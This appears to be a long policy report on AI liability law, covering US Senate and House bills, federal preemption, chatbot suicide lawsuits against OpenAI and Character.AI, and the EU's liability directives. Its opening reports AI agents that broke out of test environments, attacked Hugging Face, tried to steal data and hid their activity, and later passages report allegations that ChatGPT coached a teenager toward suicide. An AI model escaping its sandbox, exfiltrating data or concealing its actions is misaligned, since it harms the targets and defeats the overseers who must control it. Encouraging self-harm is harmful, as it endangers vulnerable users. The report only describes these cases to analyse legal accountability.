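### Two proposals for AI agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents tried to steal data and hide their activity, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

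The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not fit these cases well. It generally requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without permission or to damage it, and the developer of a runaway agent may have intended neither. The Act lets victims sue violators but expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design. Weil, now at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

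Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on such attacks on September 30. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, and praised the common law for its ability to adapt. But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm wanted strict liability for deployers as well, in cases of serious injury or death connected to an AI cyberattack. He also suggested that consumers should be able to sue under the hacking law for other losses.

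Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a different rule for their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced that week. Hawley described it as punishing "reckless" design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. 葉 reports terms that are stricter for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.

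That is a negligence standard, since recklessness normally requires that the defendant knew about a risk and ignored it. A developer that never tested whether its agent could hack might not be reckless, because it did not know about the danger. But a jury could decide that it should have known, so the bill would give developers less reason to avoid testing.

Negligence is an unusually low bar for criminal punishment, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Juries may be reluctant to convict an engineer for misjudging which safeguards were reasonable when experts disagree about that.

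Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm from their agents even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.

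Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payroll company's database without anyone telling it to, and the company spends $20 million on recovery. If the developer had skipped a cheap safeguard that its rivals used, it would probably be liable under any of the four proposals that covered the incident. The proposals differ more when the developer had used every safeguard known at the time.

| Proposal | Basis of the developer's liability | A developer that used every known safeguard | Form in which it appeared |
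|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, an inadequate warning or a broken promise | Probably not liable for negligent design, but possibly under the strict liability route | Senate bill, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Failure to take care against foreseeable harm | Probably not liable | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Not liable | Announced around October 1, 2026 |
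| CLAIM Act | Harm from the developer's agent | Liable | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The Hugging Face attack would raise another difficulty under the AI LEAD Act. Product liability traditionally covers products a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI could argue that it had not yet done either with agents still in testing. The Hawley and Murphy bill deals with hacking directly, so it seems a better fit for accidents inside a laboratory.

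None of these liability standards would solve the judgment-proof problem, but the CLAIM Act would do the most to make developers pay for smaller accidents whose damages they could afford.

### Would state tort suits survive?

The Trump administration has also embraced liability, as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Weil also prefers liability to detailed rules, but he thinks existing law would let many careful developers avoid paying for disasters.

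Most existing liability law is state law. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could therefore remove the lawsuits on which the administration says it relies. Whether it did so would depend on the wording. The Supreme Court has read similar clauses differently:

- In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal boating statute displaced any differing state "law or regulation." The Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller, because those words most naturally referred to statutes and regulations and another clause preserved common-law liability.
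- In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a statute displaced additional state "requirements" for medical devices. The Court dismissed negligence and strict liability claims over a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved, because a tort duty is also a requirement.

A clause that expressly preserves lawsuits helps plaintiffs but does not guarantee that they can sue. The federal auto safety statute had such a clause, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices.

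#### The failed moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws and regulations on AI for ten years, except generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems. Ordinary negligence suits would probably have survived, because negligence law applies to everyone and the ban used the same phrase, "law or regulation," as the boating statute.

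Rhode Island's H 5224 would have been more vulnerable to the moratorium because it would create a special liability rule for AI models, and the House text expressly treated civil liability as one of the burdens that states could not impose on AI alone. The moratorium could therefore have preserved the existing law that Weil considers inadequate while stopping states from enforcing the bills he helped design.

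Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot abolish state tort claims by itself.

#### The Great American AI Act

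Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors argue that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50," so people's protection should not depend on where they live, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

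In return, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes this as turning the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. The government could enforce these standards through civil penalties and court orders.

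These remedies do not compensate victims, so the draft's effect on tort suits matters. Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, because the sponsors present the draft mainly as a replacement for state safety statutes. A state law that made only frontier developers strictly liable would be more likely to be preempted. If a developer broke its federal safety plan and people died as a result, their families could cite the plan as evidence, as they could under California's SB 53.

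The interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* told Trahan that many Democrats were unhappy about preemption and asked why she had accepted it. She began by saying that her negotiations with Obernolte had not started with preemption. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because some companies and members of Congress, including House Democratic leaders, opposed it. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which came four months later, would add compensation for victims, which the June draft's penalties do not provide.

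#### The Senate's duty of care

By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating another bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reports that the bill would give developers a duty to design their most advanced products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

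The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so its effect on tort suits was unclear. The wording is especially important because the government would have the power to block releases. Suppose the government allows a developer to release a model without monitoring its users, and a criminal then uses the model in the hospital cyberattack. The families would argue that reasonable care required monitoring. If the law displaced additional state "requirements," the developer could cite *Riegel* and ask the court to dismiss the case.

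| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Ordinary state tort suits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (House version) | No enforcement for ten years, with exceptions | Probably survive |
| AI LEAD Act | Displaces only laws that conflict with it | Survive unless they conflict |
| Trump America AI Act | Displaces some, but lets states protect people more | Mostly survive |
| Great American AI Act | Displaces some for three years | Probably survive |
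| Senate duty-of-care bill | Displaces state AI laws | Undecided |

None of the liability or preemption proposals is known to have passed both chambers of Congress by early December 2026. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

The parties are less clearly divided over liability than over regulation. Hawley has worked with Democrats on three of the bills described here, but at the September hearing most of his Republican colleagues emphasized competition with China. The administration's support for liability may help such bills, though Bessent and Sacks have defended existing law rather than a new right to sue.

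### Looking for the scholars' influence

The statement Mackenzie Arnold prepared for the Senate is the clearest documented contact on liability between the funded network and Congress. In it, LawAI recommended making AI developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under that rule, the families in the hospital cyberattack would not have to prove negligence.

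None of the four liability proposals is known to include that rule. The AI LEAD Act bases liability on defects, the Blackburn draft and the Hawley and Murphy bill base it on reasonable care, and the CLAIM Act concerns harm from AI agents of any kind. Ohm's proposal at the September hearing is closer to the rule, but he has no known connection to Open Philanthropy's grants, and strict liability is a standard idea in tort law.

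Another witness at that hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that Open Philanthropy has funded. He recommended that Congress require independent evaluators inside AI companies and better monitoring of agents. Both news reports attribute the recommendations on liability to Ohm.

The AI LEAD Act shows even less sign of drawing on the funded scholarship. Its summary names 12 endorsers, including trial lawyers, parents' groups and child safety organizations, and none of them is among the grant recipients covered here. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, is the only endorser that had also sponsored SB 1047. Neither the summary nor *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, is known to cite Weil, Ramakrishnan or Trout.

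Some of the scholars were in touch with people who lobby Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published a report on AI liability a month before the senators introduced the AI LEAD Act. In it, the group thanked Weil, Trout, Alan Chan and LawAI co-founder Cullen O'Keefe for their comments. The acknowledgment shows that their ideas were circulating in Washington, but not that the bill's drafters used them.

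LawAI and CSIS held an event on escaped AI agents in August 2026, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote, according to LawAI (2026). Subramanyam had joined in releasing the Great American AI Act draft in June, so the event could not have influenced it.

The CLAIM Act most closely resembles Weil's work. Like Rhode Island's H 5224, it would protect third parties from AI misconduct even when the developer was careful. Weil had been promoting that approach for more than a year and commented on AI agents in the press the same week. But he has no documented role in drafting the bill, and the summer's incidents would have given any legislator a reason to propose something similar.

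Hawley disagrees with several of the scholars about antitrust exemptions. Weil and Friedman both suggest them so that AI companies can cooperate on safety. At the September hearing, Hawley rejected any such exemption and accused the companies of wanting to write their own rules while avoiding responsibility for their products.

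## Chatbot death and self-harm lawsuits as tests of liability

While Congress debated new liability rules, families and state officials were already suing chatbot companies over suicides and other harms. Neither the liability scholars nor Open Philanthropy brought these suits, which have no known connection to its grants. The suits are the first to put several disputed questions about AI and tort law before judges, such as whether a chatbot is a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output. Judges have answered few of these questions so far. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court records and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026.

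### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, most of them created by users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had long and intimate conversations with these characters before he died by suicide in 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent, Alphabet. Google had recently rehired both founders in a deal that brought the startup $2.7 billion, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

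Garcia claimed that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that the defendants' negligence had caused her son's death. Her other claims included deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would allow a case based on them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She dismissed the emotional distress claim and removed Alphabet as a defendant, but kept Google and the founders. Garcia could now demand documents and testimony from the defendants, but she still had to prove that the app had caused her son's death.

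The case never reached that point. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia permanently dropped the suit on October 15. The terms are not in the public record. Moen reports that another plaintiff's filing describes a "global settlement" between the same defendants and many claimants.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and coached him toward suicide, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing before releasing the model. Their claims include negligence, strict product liability for defective design and inadequate warnings, and wrongful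 death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and that Section 230 barred the claims.

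OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as a safeguard that worked, but his parents can reply that the company's system detected the danger more than 100 times and still continued the conversation.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI, so that one trial judge could decide the legal questions they share. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None of them is known to have led to a trial or a ruling on OpenAI's liability. Each family will have to prove its own case, even if the judge decides the shared questions in the families' favor.

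### The suits that followed

Several later suits involve people who were not using the chatbot.

| Suit | Person harmed | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | A user who killed his mother and then himself | A federal judge let the case continue in April 2026 |
| First County Bank against OpenAI | Soelberg's mother, a non-user | One of the coordinated California cases |
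| Florida State University shooting suit against OpenAI | A man whom a gunman killed, a non-user | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Stalking suit against OpenAI | A woman who feared her ex-boyfriend, a non-user | A judge temporarily locked his account in April 2026 |
| Suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot | A 13-year-old user | Recently filed |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Consumers, especially children | No ruling yet |

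The April ruling in the Soelberg case was procedural. OpenAI wanted the federal case dismissed or paused because of the related suit in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused because the state case would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death. The suit over Gemini, which is even newer, alleges that the chatbot helped a girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

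The state suits rely mainly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

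A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers generally does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death. The state suits are easier to win than the families' suits in that respect, but they may never resolve whether a chatbot can be the legal cause of a suicide. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for children and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

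### Is a chatbot a product?

In Garcia, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Product liability would therefore probably not cover a complaint about the philosophy that a character taught a child.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls it "a complete game-changer" because it opens the door to strict product liability for AI. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says the question of whether AI is a product was still open when the case settled. The second reading is safer because Conway ruled before either side had presented evidence, and other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision. She denied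 the defendants' request to appeal immediately in July 2025, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

The coordinated California cases may produce a more influential answer on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, and National Law Review predicts that this description will decide the case if the court accepts it. That prediction is too strong for Raine's case, because his parents are also suing for negligence, which does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

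No court has yet decided that a chatbot's design was defective. Conway ruled only that Garcia could try to prove a defect. The families in California say that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and emotionally engaging, and they will probably have to identify a safer design. That should be easier than in many catastrophe cases, since it is easy to imagine a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide.

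### Free speech and Section 230

Companies have often defeated suits over books, songs and games by citing the First Amendment. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Character Technologies cited these cases and argued that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection. It added that its users have a right to receive those words, and that a court would violate this right by ordering changes to the characters.

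Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question open, so Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, overstates the ruling when it says she found the output unprotected because it lacks human intention. Conway did draw on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted that the First Amendment covers an algorithm's output when no human is making the choices.

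Defenders of free speech criticized the ruling. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the civil liberties group FIRE calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory." The American Enterprise Institute argues in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she got the question wrong. Their criticism is strongest for claims about what a character said and weaker for claims about a missing age check, because a court can order an age check without restricting the content of any conversation.

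Section 230 did not feature in Conway's ruling, and no known decision addresses whether it protects a chatbot company from a suicide claim. The closest guidance comes from social media litigation. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge has since refused to overturn the verdict.

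The plaintiff's lawyers in a social media addiction case won by focusing on how the platforms worked rather than on what other users had posted. Plaintiffs are now using the same strategy against chatbots. But Meta calls the strategy an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and it expects to win on appeal, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation*.

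### Warnings and causation

Conway allowed Garcia's claim that Character Technologies had breached a manufacturer's duty to warn users. The Florida State University case raises the separate question of whether a company must warn other people about a dangerous user. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

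California requires something similar of therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), its Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company differs from a therapist, in part because it has millions of users whom its employees never meet. But the comparison would be stronger if the company's monitoring system had already flagged a user as violent.

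Causation is the families' biggest obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the link between a defendant's negligence and the death. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a negligent defendant can be liable only if its conduct left the victim unable to control the suicidal impulse. OpenAI argues that Raine had been suicidal for years, which suggests both that he might have died without ChatGPT and that something else was responsible for his state of mind.

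Families in four of the early suits against OpenAI argue that the court should presume negligence because the company broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That presumption could make their cases easier to prove. But because the law requires a deliberate act, a jury would have to decide whose intentions count when a model encourages a suicide that nobody at the company wanted. California has no rule like Rhode Island's H 5224, which would resolve a similar question by presuming that the model had the necessary mental state.

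### What could carry over to a catastrophe

If the families in the hospital cyberattack sued in a court that followed Conway's approach, they could argue that the model's website was defective because it lacked a system for detecting hackers, much as Garcia argued that Character.AI lacked age checks. They would have more trouble arguing that the malware was a defect, since the developer could describe it as the model's expression. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help some of their claims, but they would still have to overcome the developer's argument that the criminal was to blame.

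Access to company records is likely to carry over more fully. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge in the stalking case ordered OpenAI to give the ex-boyfriend's chat logs to the woman's lawyers within days of her filing suit. She had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and no account of hers was at issue. The hospital families could ask for the criminal's logs in the same way if they could identify his account and the developer had run the model on its own computers.

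The public may learn less from these lawsuits than the plaintiffs do. OpenAI filed Raine's chat transcripts under seal, and his family then chose to keep only some of them sealed, according to OpenAI (2025). Garcia settled before a trial could make Character.AI's internal documents public.

Most of these suits concern a user's own death and involve no criminal, so they do not test the hardest issues in a catastrophe. The Florida State University shooting and the killing of Soelberg's mother are closer tests, because the victims were non-users whom someone else chose to kill. If a judge rules that OpenAI owed these victims a duty of care, the hospital families could cite the decision directly. A ruling for OpenAI would weaken their case, although they could point out that writing malware contributes more to a crime than talking with someone already planning one.

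Non-users met another obstacle in November 2026, when a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over the effects of social media on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts sought money for harm that had reached them through their students, so they are more like a business that loses customers because of a cyberattack than a patient who dies in one.

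The sums are also much smaller than they would be in a catastrophe. If all 33 coordinated suits concerned a death (not all do) and each led to a $10 million award, OpenAI would owe $330 million. That is slightly more than the $300 million of insurance it reportedly had in 2025, but far less than the cost of the disasters that worry Weil. Punitive damages in the social media case equaled compensatory damages, whereas Weil's clinical-trial example requires punitive damages 200 times as large as compensatory damages.

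Character Technologies, one of the defendants, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, although investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," Dupré reports, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Anyone with an unpaid claim may now have to share the proceeds of a sale with the company's other creditors. This makes Conway's decision to keep Google in the case more important. Victims of a small AI company could recover much more if courts also held its wealthy backers liable, though Garcia would have had to prove that Google knew about the danger and gave the startup substantial help.

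The October state suits come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. They cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states also want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving AI unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would work like ex ante regulation, a large step from a claim that a company misled its customers, and a judge might well leave it to legislators. The demand uses the vocabulary of AI safety research but has no documented link to the scholars or their funder.

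### Changes at the companies

Both companies have added protections since the suits began. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, six months after Conway's ruling.

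The timing fits the theory that liability makes companies more careful, but it does not prove that the lawsuits were responsible. Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI launched its teen product two months after Florida sued, but in the same month that Meta settled with the states over children's safety. Without internal documents, it is hard to say how much of the change came from fear of damages.

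Parental controls and age limits would do almost nothing to stop a cyberattack or a runaway agent. They have a low elasticity in Weil's formula, so a suicide that they could have prevented would justify only a small share of the punitive damages for catastrophic risk. Longer testing before release, which the Raines say OpenAI skipped, is more relevant because a company could use the extra time to check whether the model can write dangerous malware as well as whether its chatbot encourages suicide.

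## Europe's withdrawn AI Liability Directive and revised Product Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two liability directives that would apply to AI. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove negligence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive makes software companies strictly liable for defects, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law.

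Neither directive has a known link to Open Philanthropy's grants. The European Commission's withdrawn proposal, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022), traces the work to an expert group that began in 2018, before Weil started his research on AI in 2023.

### Help with proof

In most EU countries, someone suing over an injury usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission worried that victims would give up if they had to explain how a company's mistake had led an opaque AI system to hurt them. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove.

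Under the withdrawn directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a "high-risk" AI system if a victim had a plausible claim. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. It does not automatically include general-purpose chatbots, so victims of a frontier model might not have benefited.

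Courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output if:

1. the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm,
2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and
3. the output had caused the harm.

The company could have tried to disprove the link. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. These rules would have eased the causation problem that the RAND primer describes in American law, but they would not have helped people harmed by a system whose developer had been careful.

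### The argument over strict liability and insurance

In October 2020, the European Parliament had asked for more, namely strict liability for certain AI technologies combined with compulsory insurance. This only partly resembles Weil's later proposal, because the Parliament's rule would have applied to the operators of AI systems, while Weil focuses on developers.

In the Commission's public consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with insurance, but most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to wait, reasoning that AI products that could endanger the public were not yet widely available. It promised to review the question five years after member states had adopted the directive. Even on the Parliament's last timetable, that review would not have come until about 2033.

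In September 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service published a study of the proposed AI Liability Directive by Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany. Hacker criticized the Commission's analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability as thin, discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software. In another study for the Parliament, published in July 2025, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

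### The withdrawal

The proposal had drawn criticism for some time before it was withdrawn. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, was concerned in 2024 about overlap with the product liability rules but saw enough gaps to continue. In January 2025, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked for the proposal to be withdrawn, calling it unnecessarily complex, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*.

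Voss still planned to finish the law by February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on February 3, 2025, but eight days later the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" and left open the possibility of another proposal.

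US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the withdrawal, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The internal market committee's opposition to the proposal supports the latter point.

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake," Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Some in the industry hoped the withdrawal would simplify a patchwork of AI rules, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Parliament declined to challenge the decision, which became official in October 2025. Voss's chief of staff, Kai Zenner, later told Tech Policy Press that leaving AI safety to insurers could hurt small European companies, which mostly use AI that others built and might not be able to afford insurance.

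### Software as a product

The revised Product Liability Directive passed more easily than the AI Liability Directive. The EU adopted it in 2024 to replace a 1985 law. The final text, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. American bills such as the AI LEAD Act would do something similar.

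The revised Product Liability Directive does not treat information as a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information and falls outside it. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between Character.AI's features and the ideas its characters expressed.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after its release. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defense if the defect came from software under their control, including a faulty update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

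A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also helps with the evidence:

- **Disclosure:** if the claim is plausible, the defendant has to hand over relevant evidence. If it does not, the court presumes a defect.
- **Obvious malfunctions:** the court presumes a defect if a product plainly malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
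- **Complex cases:** if proof is excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption. The victim does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The defendant can rebut each presumption.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who suffers covered harm can sue, whether or not they used the product. So can their heirs and insurers that have taken over their claims. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and any data used for work. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not count by themselves. The AI Liability Directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any harm for which national law allowed compensation, so its withdrawal matters most to victims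 whom product liability leaves out.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a model and a company builds it into a medical device, an injured patient can sue the company but not the hobbyist. A large developer that released a model for free would find it harder to use this exclusion, because an activity can be commercial even if the developer charges nothing.

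Developers of advanced AI may benefit more from the "development risk" defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with available scientific knowledge. This defense could excuse some of the unpredictable AI failures for which Weil wants strict liability. It would be harder to use if the developer's model was known to behave unpredictably, since under the directive's preamble a manufacturer would be liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior.

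### Progress before the deadline

As of August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the necessary laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known progress.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law implementing the directive, on October 8, and that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. At least four of the 27 countries are therefore ready, and many of the others seem likely to miss the deadline. In a late country, a victim cannot sue a company under the directive itself and has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

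The revised Product Liability Directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A model released earlier stays under the old rules unless an update or continued learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

The laws will also differ between countries. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development risk defense, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A company could therefore owe damages in Finland, but not in Germany, for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

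### A faulty update under both directives

Suppose a city uses a robot lawnmower in a public park. The manufacturer sends out an update that makes the mower's AI worse at recognizing people lying down. The next day, the mower injures a sunbather, causing €40,000 in medical bills and lost income. Assume the mower counts as a high-risk AI system.

Under the AI Liability Directive, she could have asked a court to order the manufacturer to release its test records. If the records showed that the update fell short of the AI Act's accuracy requirement, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the mower's error. Under the Product Liability Directive, she can point to an obvious malfunction and does not need to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If another company supplied a defective AI component, she can recover the full amount from either company.

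| Complication | AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer met every legal duty | She would probably have lost | She can still win |
| Nobody could have discovered the flaw | She would probably have lost | She loses where the development risk defense applies |
| The city ignored the mower's instructions | She could have sued the city, with the same help in proving causation | She has no claim against the city under the directive |
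| The city loses money while the park is closed | The city could have sued if national law covered the loss | The city has no claim |

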